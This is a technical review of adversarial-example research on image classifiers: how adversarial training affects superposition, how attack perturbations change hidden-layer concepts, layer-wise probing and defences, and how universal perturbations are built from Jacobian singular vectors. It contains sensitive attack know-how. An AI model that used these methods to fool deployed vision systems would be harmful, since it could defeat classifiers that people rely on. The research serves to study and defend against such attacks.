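Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to join the two accounts. He trained small networks to reconstruct 100 features from 20 dimensions, and made 70 of the features weak so that they would count as non-robust. Adversarial training caused the networks to drop exactly those 70, which left fewer features to share the space. The design made this match easy to obtain. A weak feature could never exceed 0.2, while the strong ones reached 6, and the attack could be as large as a tenth of the average input norm. By a rough calculation that is around 1, several times the maximum for a weak feature, so the attacker could easily erase weak features or create false ones.

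## Whether adversarial training makes a layer easier to decompose

If overlapping feature directions help an attacker, a network trained to resist attacks should have less overlap, and its hidden layers should be easier to split into components. Elhage and colleagues tested this briefly in 2022 by training small networks against attacks calculated from the weights, each aimed at a randomly chosen feature. Superposition fell, but it disappeared only when the attacks reached 80% of the input's L2 norm, which they considered unreasonably large. Gorton and Lewis investigated further, first in the same kind of small network and then in ResNet18, a convolutional image classifier.

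### Counting features in a small network

The small network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then rebuilds them:

h = Wx  and  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column j of W is the direction v_j that represents feature j. Training minimises the squared difference between x′ and x. The sparsity S is the probability that a feature is zero in a given input.

Because the features are known, one can count how many the network represents. The measure is features per dimension, ‖W‖²_F / m, where m is the number of hidden units and ‖W‖²_F is the sum of the squared lengths of W's columns. A column's length is about 1 if the network represents that feature and about 0 if it ignores it, so the sum is roughly the number of represented features. If the 20 hidden units stored all 100 features, the result would be 100/20 = 5. Any value above 1 means superposition. Gorton and Lewis print the formula with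 their symbol for the 100 features as the divisor, but this must be a slip, because the result could then hardly exceed 1.

A short calculation suggests why vulnerability should follow this measure. Suppose k directions of length 1 are spread evenly over m dimensions. The squared dot products of any one direction with all k, including itself, then add up to k/m. For example, when four classes form two opposite pairs in two dimensions, the squared dot products are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 4/2. Ignoring the ReLU, the best L2 attack on one output therefore moves it √(k/m) times as far as an attack of the same size could without overlap, so the squared error is k/m times as large.

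### Changing sparsity, then changing the training

Gorton and Lewis first trained 30 networks on data in which the share of active features ranged from 100% down to 10%, and attacked each with perturbations of 10% of the average input norm. Elhage and colleagues had looked for the change that most disturbs one output, but a change that disturbs many outputs slightly can increase the total squared error more. Gorton and Lewis therefore took one step along the gradient of the total error, after adding a little noise to the input to get around inactive ReLUs.

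Sparser data produced more features per dimension and greater vulnerability. When Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with calculated attacks, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, but they argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, since fewer ReLUs are active on sparse inputs and less of the attack gets through.

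Vulnerability dropped at one point in the series, where the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs (two features with opposite directions). Gorton and Lewis don't explain the drop, but the ReLU may be part of the reason. When one feature of a pair is active, the other's reading is negative, so the ReLU returns zero and a small attack cannot change that output. In a pentagon, each active feature raises the readings of its two neighbours by about 0.31, which can expose their outputs to attack as well.

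Gorton and Lewis then trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these robust networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis suggest informally that ordinary training reduces the average interference, which is small when features are rarely active together, while adversarial training has to reduce the worst-case interference. They believe they were the first to show that robustness affects superposition, although Elhage and colleagues had already found signs of this in a brief trial.

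In one pair of networks examined closely, the average overlap between different features was twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. The robust network may have arranged its features better, or it may have stored fewer of them. If a network dropped 30 of its 100 features and left the rest in place, only 49% of the pairs would still overlap, so the average would roughly halve. Plots of the overlaps also showed very similar arrangements in robust and ordinary networks. However, the robust networks were often harder to attack than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement probably matters too.

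Another weakness of the measure is that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes it, as Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. A network with 100 columns of length 0.7 gets the same score as one with 49 columns of length 1. Adversarial training could therefore lower the score by shrinking every column, without removing any feature.

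Elimadi's 2026 replication helps with this problem by counting the columns whose length had fallen below 0.01. Adversarially trained networks had more of these columns than ordinary networks at all four sparsity levels he tested in the range 0.78 to 0.90, even when all features had the same strength. But he chose this range because the effect was consistent there. At a sparsity of 0.98 or more, both kinds of network kept every feature. If the features of real networks are that sparse, adversarial training may not remove any.

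Elimadi also reports that the features the robust networks kept had a total overlap of about −1 with the others, and takes this as a sign of antipodal pairs. That conclusion doesn't follow, because in any set of unit vectors that adds up to zero, each vector's dot products with the others sum to −1. The vectors could form a triangle or a pentagon instead of an opposite pair.

### Sparse autoencoders on ResNet18

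The true features of a real classifier are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis measured indirectly how easily its layers decompose. They used ResNet18 models that Hadi Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet, one with ordinary training and the others with adversarial training at L2 limits of 1, 3 and 5. Gorton and Lewis then trained SAEs on the outputs of the network's four main stages and compared how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations.

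The paper gives the widths of these outputs as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are the widths of the larger ResNet-50. A standard ResNet18 has 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, and Stevinson and colleagues also give 512 as the width of its final representation. Each SAE had eight times as many components as its input had channels, so the SAEs for a ResNet18 would have between 512 and 4,096 components.

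To make the comparison fair, they used SAEs that keep only the k largest coefficients for each input, with k equal to 8, 16 or 32. They also rescaled each model's activations by their mean and standard deviation, because activations with a smaller range would otherwise have smaller errors. For a given k, the more robust models consistently had lower reconstruction error.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many components were active on 100,000 images per condition. FGSM is an attack that takes a single gradient step:

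| Average active components | First layer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 36.0 | 32.9 | 61.6 | 72.8 | 126.0 |
| FGSM | 46.2 | 42.4 | 67.6 | 75.0 | 128.1 |
| PGD | 40.4 | 42.1 | 75.9 | 101.5 | 351.4 |

PGD nearly tripled the number at the last stage. An attack that worked by activating many overlapping features would have this effect. But an SAE learns to describe ordinary activations sparsely, so it may need more components for any unusual vector. The experiment had no comparison with random noise of the same size, which would have helped separate these explanations.

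### What lower reconstruction error shows

More superposition plausibly raises an SAE's reconstruction error, because a layer with more features gives the SAE more to learn, usually has more features active at once, and makes similar features easier to confuse. But Gorton and Lewis reason in the opposite direction, from lower error to less superposition, and write that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error.

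A layer can also be easier to decompose because each image activates fewer features, even if the layer has no less superposition. For example, suppose two layers have no superposition because all their feature directions are at right angles, but a typical image activates 8 features in one layer and 20 in the other. An SAE limited to 8 active components can reconstruct the first layer exactly, but not the second. Adversarial training might similarly reduce the number of active features by teaching a network to ignore faint textures.

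The activations might also occupy fewer dimensions, which rescaling would not correct because it only removes differences in overall size. An older experiment suggests that robust networks can use either many or few dimensions. *Parseval Networks* (2017) describes a method that limits how much each layer can magnify a small change, and compares it with another training method that also improved robustness. At layers 3 and 4, the data occupied about 81% and 56% of the available dimensions in the Parseval networks, but only 0.4% with the other method. An SAE could probably reconstruct the second kind of layer much more easily, no matter how its features overlapped.

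Bereska and colleagues used SAEs differently and got a mixed result. They added up each component's coefficients over many inputs and calculated its share p_i of the total. The number of effective features is then

F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Four components with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition. In small networks with known features, the SAE-based measure correlated at 0.94 with the value calculated directly from the weights.

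They then applied it to networks trained against PGD. Adversarial training increased the number of effective features with two classes, up to doubling it, but could reduce the number by up to 60% with ten classes. The effect also depended on network size. Networks with a single hidden layer of 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features and the late layers gained up to four times as many. The gain in the late layers disappeared when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width.

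Their explanation is that a network with spare capacity adds defensive features, while one that is short of capacity has to drop some features. If so, the two sets of results may be compatible, because a ResNet18 has much less spare capacity on ImageNet's 1,000 classes than on CIFAR-10's ten. But the explanation doesn't neatly fit their results on three-class tasks, where moderate adversarial training often increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it, and they don't know why.

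The two measures can also give conflicting results for the same layer. If a layer has 100 equally common features but only one is active at a time, F is 100 and an SAE can describe each input with one component. If another layer has 20 equally common features and ten are active at a time, F is only 20, but an SAE limited to eight components per input must leave something out. A robust model could therefore have both more effective features and lower reconstruction error. A fourfold increase in F doesn't prove superposition by itself, since a layer that started with few effective features could still have fewer effective features than neurons. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only for comparisons, partly because an SAE can split one feature into several or merge several into one.

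A direct test would be to change superposition in a real network and measure whether robustness changes. Gorton and Lewis say they had no way to do this. Stevinson and colleagues came closest with their bottleneck before the last layer. In their vision transformer, widening the bottleneck cut the average absolute cosine between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12 but barely helped against attacks on CIFAR-10. This result doesn't show what would happen if overlap were reduced throughout the network, which Bereska and colleagues suggest trying through architectural changes.

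### Benefits and costs for a defender

On ResNet18, an SAE of a given sparsity misses less of a robust model's activations than of a standard model's. This is encouraging for a defender who wants to inspect the classifier's components, because the SAE leaves out less that an attack could exploit. The defender would still need to train a new SAE for the robust model, and lower error does not guarantee that the components mean anything to a person.

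Earlier research found robust models easier to interpret. Gorton and Lewis attribute this to reduced superposition, which would let each neuron represent a single concept. Bereska and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, since some of their robust networks had a larger number of effective features than the ordinary ones. They suggest that robust networks may instead replace obscure shortcuts with features closer to those people use. Elimadi lists the link between reduced superposition and interpretability in real models as an open question.

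If robustness does require less superposition, a more robust network will represent fewer features, because superposition lets a network behave like a larger one. Gorton and Lewis describe this trade-off as unavoidable if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples. This trade-off would help to explain why adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean images.

The harm from losing weak features is easy to underestimate in a network that only reconstructs its input. In Elimadi's experiment, adversarial training removed 70 weak features, all of which ordinary training kept at the two highest sparsity levels. These features made up only about 0.3% of the total squared signal, so dropping them barely affected reconstruction. Losing faint but predictive patterns could harm a classifier much more. A wider network may avoid some of this loss if Bereska and colleagues are right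 about spare capacity, but its late layers might then contain more features for the defender to identify.

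## Splitting the effect of an attack inside image classifiers into components

Gorton and Lewis counted how many components an attack activates in ResNet18, but a count doesn't show which components change the prediction. A year earlier, Mikriukov and colleagues had looked for those components in five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: VGG-11, SqueezeNet, MobileNetV3, ResNet18 and ResNet50. They believed they were the first to study how attacks affect the concepts in hidden layers. *Adversarial TCAV* (2020) had briefly tested how far attacks move images from a concept's direction, but Mikriukov and colleagues examined the change that attacks cause in much more detail.

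They chose 50 images from each of eight classes: taxi, fire truck, garbage truck, pickup truck, horse, zebra, orange and banana. They used three gradient-based methods to attack every image towards each of the other seven classes in all five networks. This produced 42,000 attacked images (8 × 7 × 50 × 3 × 5).

Two of the three methods, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), are almost the same. BIM clips each pixel to within ε of its original value after every step, which is exactly PGD's projection under an L-infinity limit. The third method, the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), searches for the smallest change that works. A fourth attack adds ready-made patches that push networks towards "banana" to 400 images. A patch changes only one region of an image, but the change is visible.

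### How the change grows with depth

To measure the effect of the latent perturbation, Mikriukov and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between g(x) and g(x + d) at four layers of each network. The similarity fell with depth for every network, attack and pair of classes. In the last layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet, it dropped to nearly 0.2 under BIM and PGD. C&W usually caused a smaller drop. The patches reduced similarity about as much as BIM and PGD in the early layers, but only about as much as C&W in the last layers.

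To reduce a vector h's cosine similarity with its original direction to 0.2, an attack must add a vector at least √(1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.98 times as long as h, so the latent perturbation is at least about as large as the original representation. Mikriukov and colleagues call the perturbation's growth a "snowball effect" and describe the decline in similarity as exponential, although four layers are very few to judge the shape of the curve.

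A simple bound shows how a small change can become so large. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives it for a ReLU network. If δ_l is the latent perturbation at layer l and W_l is that layer's weight matrix, then

‖δ_l‖ ≤ σ_max(W_l) · ‖δ_(l−1)‖

where σ_max, the largest singular value, is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Ten layers that each stretched the perturbation by 1.5 would make it about 58 times as long. But the bound gives only the worst case. In the two-unit example, σ_max is √2, and the change (0.1, −0.1), which has length 0.14, grows to 0.2 at the input (1, 0.5), exactly the maximum. At (0.5, 1) the same change disappears. The cosine also depends on the size of h, so it falls only if the perturbation grows faster than the representation does.

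Later measurements suggest that the growth is uneven across layers. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compared attacks with harmless transformations of the same images in 12 combinations of dataset and model. The attacks were much more often amplified beyond the level seen for the harmless changes, and a single step between layers often accounted for most of the total amplification. In vision transformers, *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) found that 80–100% of the embeddings in layers 0 to 2 kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their clean versions. The change grew in later layers, and the MLP blocks, which process each position separately, seemed the most susceptible. *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025) used the uneven effect of attacks on different layers to build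 a detector.

### Changes to the concepts in an image

Mikriukov and colleagues then focused on one deep layer in each network, where the perturbations were large. At such a layer, a convolutional network produces a grid of vectors. A component is a direction in the space of these vectors, and its coefficients form a map of where in the image it is present.

They ran the factorisation on clean images and on attacked images, then paired the resulting concepts by how much their maps overlapped. In ResNet18, when fire trucks were attacked to look like taxis, a "windshield" concept remained but highlighted different areas. BIM also produced a new concept that they could not interpret. The importance weight of a "cabin bottom" concept fell from −7.61 to −24.97 under BIM and −27.45 under C&W. C&W replaced the fewest concepts in every network, but it still changed their importance. In the fire-truck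 example, the correlation between the weights before and after the attack was 0.76.

Some of this difference may come from the method, because two factorisations of different clean images would also disagree somewhat. Mikriukov and colleagues do not report how much. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) instead measured the strength of named concepts, which avoids matching two separately discovered lists. For example, when an attack on CIFAR-10 changed an aeroplane into a bird, the model's attention for "sky" spread into the lower part of the image.

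### How many components an attack needs

The number of components needed to describe a latent perturbation indicates how simple it is. Mikriukov and colleagues applied PCA to the perturbations and counted how many principal components it took to retain a given share of the variance. They reported the counts as percentages of the layer's width. The table gives a selection, with approximate numbers of components in brackets:

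| Network (width of layer) | Attack | 50% of variance | 90% of variance | 99% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (512) | BIM | 11.5% (59) | 58.3% (298) | 91.5% (468) |
| VGG-11 (512) | C&W | 6.5% (33) | 47.4% (243) | 86.1% (441) |
| VGG-11 (512) | Patch | 0.4% (2) | 19.6% (100) | 66.9% (343) |
| MobileNet (960) | PGD | 3.8% (36) | 35.7% (343) | 77.9% (748) |
| ResNet50 (2,048) | PGD | 2.7% (55) | 23.7% (485) | 56.0% (1,147) |
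| ResNet50 (2,048) | C&W | 1.3% (27) | 12.1% (248) | 30.5% (625) |
| ResNet50 (2,048) | Patch | 0.3% (6) | 7.6% (156) | 27.1% (555) |

Across all the networks and attacks, between 0.3% and 11.5% of the components held half the variance, and between 7.6% and 58.3% held 90%. The variance is uneven, since an even spread would need 50% and 90% of the components. Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that the perturbation is built from "few meaningful directions", but 90% of the variance can take 298 directions out of 512, which is hard to call few. The description fits the patch attacks best, perhaps because similar patches appear in every image. The percentages also make wide layers look simpler than they are. Under PGD or BIM, half the variance takes about as many components in ResNet50, which has the wider layer, as in ResNet18 (55 and 59).

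Ordinary activations are usually uneven too, so knowing whether attacks are unusually simple would require the same count for clean images or random noise. Using PCA may also work against the paper's claim. PCA subtracts the mean, which here is the average latent perturbation. If an attack moved every vector by the same amount in the same direction, plus a little noise, PCA would remove the shared movement and count only the directions of the noise.

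The table also cannot show that the directions are meaningful. Variance measures how much the perturbation varies along a direction, but that direction may have no effect on the later layers. Testing its effect requires changing the hidden layer along that direction and observing the output.

### Adding one component at a time

Mikriukov and colleagues did this with NMF components. Write δ for the latent perturbation of one image. The test has four steps:

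1. Replace the negative entries of the latent perturbations by zero, as NMF requires, and factorise the result into three components. Scale each component to length 1 and call it m_i.
2. Project the original perturbation onto one component. This gives (δ · m_i) m_i, the part of the perturbation that points along m_i.
3. Add a fraction γ of this part to the clean representation, giving h + γ (δ · m_i) m_i.
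4. Pass the result through the remaining layers r and record the probabilities of the original class and the target class as γ increases from 0.

For comparison, they also added the whole perturbation, giving h + γδ. At γ = 1, this is exactly the representation of the attacked image, and the target's probability was close to 1 for PGD and BIM. The probability was lower for C&W, as expected for an attack designed to find the smallest sufficient change, but it rose further when γ was increased beyond 1.

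In the cases they plotted, at least one of the three components could carry out the attack alone, and typically two could, though the probabilities changed more slowly than with the whole perturbation. The third component usually strengthened the original class. They report the same behaviour for the other networks and class pairs, and a weaker effect for components found with PCA.

Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that the third component's behaviour may come from discarding the negative entries. In the earlier four-class network, for example, the attack moves the hidden representation from (0.35, 0) to (0.15, 0.2), so δ is (−0.2, 0.2). Keeping only the positive part leaves the component (0, 1), and adding it at γ = 1 gives (0.35, 0.2). Class 1 still wins, by 0.35 to 0.2, because the component doesn't reduce the evidence for it. The component changes the prediction only when γ exceeds 1.75,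 so it has to move the representation further in its direction than the real attack did.

The success of single components is also less surprising in ResNet50 than in some other networks, because the chosen layer is the last block, after which the network only averages over positions and applies one linear layer. The margin between the target class t and the original class s therefore changes by the dot product of w_t − w_s with the averaged hidden change, where w_t and w_s are the linear layer's weight vectors for the two classes. Adding enough of any direction with a positive dot product will move the margin past zero. A stronger test would compare the NMF components with a simple alternative, such as the difference between the average representations of clean images of bananas and pickup trucks.

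Mikriukov and colleagues added each component directly to the hidden representation h. They conclude that one can replace an attack by moving h along its most prominent components, but this is true only for someone who can write to the hidden layer. The experiment does not show that any change to the pixels would produce one of these components alone.

### Components shared between attacks

If different attacks use the same directions, a defender could learn those directions once and watch for them. Mikriukov and colleagues compared the NMF components from different attacks by cosine similarity. For each pair of classes, they found at least one group of similar components from different attacks. For example, when they altered zebra images so that ResNet18 would classify them as bananas, one group contained a component from each of the four attack methods. Agreement between BIM and PGD is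 weak evidence of shared directions because the two algorithms are nearly the same. Agreement with C&W or the patch attack is stronger evidence, since C&W has a different objective and patches change only one region of the image. The patch components were the least similar to the rest.

Mikriukov and colleagues then fixed the target and varied the starting class. For attacks on ResNet50 towards "taxi", they used 7 starting classes and 3 gradient methods, with 3 components for each combination, or 63 components in total. These included two groups of about 20 similar components and several groups of about three. Each large group is about the size expected if every combination of starting class and method contributed one component, which would give 21. Both large groups included attacks that began from vehicles, animals and fruit. Other targets and networks also had at least one large group.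 They conclude that the directions depend mostly on the target class.

Discarding the negative entries probably exaggerates this result. Suppose each of four classes has its own coordinate in the hidden layer, and an attack lowers the original class's coordinate and raises the target's by the same amount. Attacks that move inputs from classes 1 and 3 to class 2 then produce the changes (−1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −1, 0), whose cosine similarity is 0.5. Setting the negative entries to zero removes the part that depends on the original class, so both changes become (0, 1, 0, 0) and their similarity rises to 1. The shared directions may still be real, and a detector could use them, but the full perturbations are likely to be less alike than their positive parts.

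The similarity also fits several explanations of adversarial examples. Mikriukov and colleagues started from the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, under which different attacks should add the same predictive patterns for a given target. Interference between classes would give a similar result, because every attack targeting class t has to increase the dot product with w_t relative to the dot product for another class.

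Mikriukov et al. (2024) proposed designing attacks that target particular concept directions and training networks against them. Gesina Schwalbe, a co-author of that paper, continued in this direction with *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025), which proposes attacking logical properties defined over concepts, instead of only the class output, as a more efficient way to make networks robust.

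### Which layers an attack changes

Perturbations grow with depth, which could make an attacked image look more like the target class at each successive layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tested this on a ResNet152 fine-tuned for CIFAR-10. At each layer they trained a linear probe, a single linear layer that predicts the class from that layer's activations. They then attacked the network's final output with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and ran the probes on the attacked images' activations.

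The probes' accuracy fell only slightly except in the very last layers, which were also the only layers where the target class's probability rose. If an attack made the network classify a dog as a car, most of the hidden layers still represented a dog. The workshop paper *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* reports the same result for the same kind of network. The forum post *Analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing* describes a similar pattern in models based on CLIP, which learns from images and captions together. The results of its probes for simple concepts such as colour changed only in the later layers. An earlier sign of this appeared in *FDA* (2019), where images reconstructed from the deep features of attacked inputs closely resembled those reconstructed from the clean inputs.

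These findings are compatible with the growth that Mikriukov and colleagues measured, since a probe reveals only changes that affect its own decision. Suppose an early layer has the representation (1, 0), its probe uses only the first number, and a later layer computes h_1 − 50h_2 and predicts the correct class if the result is positive. An attack that raises h_2 to 0.03 changes the result from 1 to −0.5, but the probe's output stays the same. The early layer must already contain the change that causes the error, even though its probe still gives the right answer, because the later layers receive no other information about the image.

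Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked the probes themselves. An attack on one probe reduced its accuracy to zero but otherwise mostly affected probes at nearby layers. The attacks fell roughly into three groups, for early, middle and late layers, and attacks on one group of layers did not generally fool probes in the other groups.

If an attack can fool only some layers at a time, combining the layers' predictions should provide protection. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defence that uses each class's third-highest score across the layers, after adjusting the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate. They combined it with a network that receives several blurred and noisy copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, the network with these inputs had a robust accuracy of 41%. Adding the layer predictions raised this to 53%, and combining three such models raised it to 72%. The best result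 on CIFAR-100 was 48%. Light adversarial training raised the best results to 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100.

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) showed that much of this protection was illusory, because the defence's randomness and its method of combining predictions hid useful gradients from the attacks in the original evaluation. With standard adaptive techniques and the same perturbation limit of 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. Small input changes can therefore mislead enough layers at once to defeat the combined prediction. The intermediate layers still indicated the true class in the original evaluation because the attacks were not designed to change them.

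Other experiments suggest that robustness comes mainly from the early layers. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021), researchers retrained some layers of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in the ordinary way. Retraining only the first two modules removed the robustness but barely affected clean accuracy. In a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the later modules mattered more. The abstract *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* also reports that early layers contribute more to robustness, though all layers contribute. An attack's effect can therefore be most visible in the last layers even if differently trained early layers would have prevented it.

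### Measuring the robustness of one layer

Both probes and retraining depend on the particular classifier one trains. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, instead asked how well any classifier could do with the output of a given layer. Take two inputs u and v from different classes. If an attacker can change each by at most ε and make their hidden representations identical, no later layers can classify both attacked inputs correctly. The smallest such ε is

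ε*(u, v) = min max(‖u − u′‖, ‖v − v′‖), over all u′ and v′ with g(u′) = g(v′)

They illustrate this with a layer that applies ReLU to each coordinate of a two-dimensional input. For the inputs u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5), changing u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5) moves each by a distance of 5 and gives both the hidden representation (4, 0). Without the ReLU, the attacker would have to make the two inputs identical, which requires moving each by about 6.02. The layer therefore makes the pair easier to confuse, and no later layer can undo this.

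Bhagoji and colleagues searched for such collisions in small networks that distinguish two classes of handwritten digits. In a fully connected network, the first linear layer and the first ReLU each noticeably raised the lowest achievable robust loss. The second linear layer raised it little further, while the second ReLU had some effect, particularly after ordinary training. Narrower layers were less robust. Linear convolutional layers did not raise the loss, because their outputs had more dimensions than the images.

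That last result shows a problem with the measure. If a layer never maps two different inputs to the same representation, an attacker has to make the inputs identical, so the layer counts as perfectly robust however badly it arranges the information. The hidden layers of convolutional networks are generally much larger than their inputs, so the measure gives almost no information about them.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) addresses this by applying a random linear projection to the hidden representation to reduce its dimension, and then measuring collisions. For example, suppose a layer turns (x_1, x_2) into (10x_1, 0.1x_2), and the projection adds the two results. Two inputs that differ by 2 in x_1 give outputs of 0 and 20, and the attacker has to move each input by about 1 to make them equal. Two inputs that differ by 2 in x_2 give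 0 and 0.2, and changing x_1 by 0.01 in each is enough. Before the projection, both pairs needed a change of 1. The projected measure therefore penalises a layer that represents the difference between classes weakly compared with other, easily changed properties of the input. It is stricter than the original measure because a random projection, unlike a trained later layer, cannot learn to amplify x_2 and ignore x_1.

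## Universal perturbations from the singular vectors of a hidden layer's Jacobian

Mikriukov and colleagues attacked a network's output and then measured how far its hidden-layer activations had moved. An attacker can also start from a hidden layer and look for the small input change that moves its activations furthest. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) used this idea to build universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single change d that fools a network on a large share of images, so the attacker can compute it once, before seeing the image to be attacked. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) had already shown that such changes exist.

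### Replacing the mapping with a matrix

The Jacobian J(x), which here takes over the letter used earlier for the loss, is the matrix of derivatives of h = g(x) with respect to the input. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which h_i changes as x_j changes. For a small change d,

g(x + d) − g(x) ≈ J(x) d

so near x the mapping g behaves like a matrix. The attacker's problem is then to

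maximise ‖J(x) d‖_q subject to ‖d‖_p = ε

where p is the norm that limits the input change and q is the norm that measures movement at the hidden layer. The solution for ε = 1 is the (p,q)-singular vector of J, and the movement it causes is the (p,q)-singular value. With p = q = 2, these are the ordinary leading singular vector and singular value. Because the approximation is linear, multiplying the vector by ε gives the solution for any other budget, and −d works as well as d.

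If J = [[2, 1], [0, 1]] and the L-infinity budget is 0.1, the change (0.1, 0.1) moves h by (0.3, 0.1), a distance of 0.316. The change (0.1, −0.1) is the same size but moves h by only (0.1, −0.1), a distance of 0.141. The (∞,2)-singular vector is therefore (1, 1). Under an L2 budget, the best direction would be about (0.85, 0.53), because the attacker has to divide the budget between the two entries and x_1 has the larger effect.

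To find one direction for many images, Khrulkov and Oseledets maximise the sum of ‖J(x_j) d‖_q^q over a batch. This is equivalent to stacking the images' Jacobians into one tall matrix and finding its singular vector. Suppose a second image has the Jacobian [[1, −1], [0, 1]]. With q = 2, the best shared change is still (0.1, 0.1), but it moves the second image's representation by only 0.1, whereas (0.1, −0.1) would move it by 0.224. A universal perturbation can therefore work much better on some images than on others. A larger q gives more weight to the hidden units that move most, and at q = ∞ only the single largest movement of any unit on any image counts.

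For the computation they used a generalised power method, which David Boyd published in 1974. Each iteration replaces d by

ψ_p′(Jᵀ ψ_q(J d))

and rescales it to length 1. Here 1/p + 1/p′ = 1, and ψ_r replaces each entry y of a vector by sign(y)|y|^(r−1). For an L-infinity limit, p′ = 1 and the outer function just takes signs, so every pixel changes by the full amount up or down. In the small example with q = 2, starting from the poor choice (1, −1) gives J d = (1, −1), then Jᵀ(1, −1) = (2, 0), whose signs are (1, 0). The next iteration gives (2, 0), then (4, 2), then (1, 1), where the method stops.

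The method can also stop at the wrong answer. In *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) give an example with the matrix [[2, 0], [0, 1]], p = 2 and q = ∞. From a random start, an adapted power method has a 29.5% chance of settling on the second coordinate and returning 1 instead of the correct value, 2. Khrulkov and Oseledets chose q = 10 as a smoother substitute for q = ∞.

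For 64 images and an early layer of the VGG-19 image classifier, the stacked Jacobian would take up about 30 terabytes. The power method needs only products of J and Jᵀ with vectors, which automatic differentiation can compute without storing the matrix. If the batch is a single image and the "hidden layer" is the loss itself, the method reduces to the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. (The paper gives p = 1 for this case, but the sign of the gradient is the solution for p = ∞.)

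### Fooling rates and transfer

Khrulkov and Oseledets used the same 64 images for every perturbation and tested on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Each pixel value could change by up to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. They measured the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. They report four layers for each of three networks, and the two VGG networks have the same four:

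| Layer | VGG-16: singular value | VGG-16: fooling rate | VGG-19: singular value | VGG-19: fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2, pooling | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, convolution 1 | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, convolution 2 | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| Block 3, convolution 3 | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

In ResNet50, the first convolution gave 44% and the other three layers gave 34% or 35%. With q = 5, the best VGG-19 perturbation reached about 63%.

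The number of images had little effect. Sixteen were enough for a fooling rate of 56% on VGG-19, and a run with 32 images took about a minute. Khrulkov and Oseledets ran the earlier algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on 128 images, which took ten minutes and gave a fooling rate of roughly 20%. That algorithm needs about 3,000 images to reach 60%.

The perturbations also transferred to other networks. The one made on VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet50 on 47%, more than those networks' own perturbations (52% and 44%). The VGG-16 perturbation reached 48% on VGG-19 and 41% on ResNet50, while the ResNet50 perturbation reached 38% and 39% on the VGG networks. Many of the perturbations look like patterns of edges and resemble pictures that other researchers had made to show what activates early edge-detecting units. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that most image networks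 learn to detect edges, so adding false edges disturbs all of them.

Newer networks are harder to fool this way. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, repeated the method on nine of them with 256 images, the same budget, and a search for the best layer and q. Fooling rates ranged from 13% for EfficientNetB3 to 50% for ResNet101, with 26% and 31% for two vision transformers. Perturbations computed on one network mostly fooled the others on 7% to 35% of images. Two of them fooled InceptionV3 on about 90% of images, although the perturbation computed on InceptionV3 itself fooled it on only 28%, and the paper does not explain this.

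Kuvshinova and colleagues also developed a sparse version, which keeps only the largest entries of d at each iteration until at most 5% of pixels change. It fooled ResNet101 on 95% of images and one of the transformers on 53%. But these pixels could change across their whole range, while the dense attack was limited to 10/255, so the higher rates do not show that sparse directions are better under the same limits. The best value of q also differed between the two papers. Khrulkov and Oseledets found that the fooling rate on VGG-19 rose until q was about 5, whereas smaller values worked better on most of the networks in the later paper. Smaller values spread the movement over more units and images, which may help a perturbation generalise.

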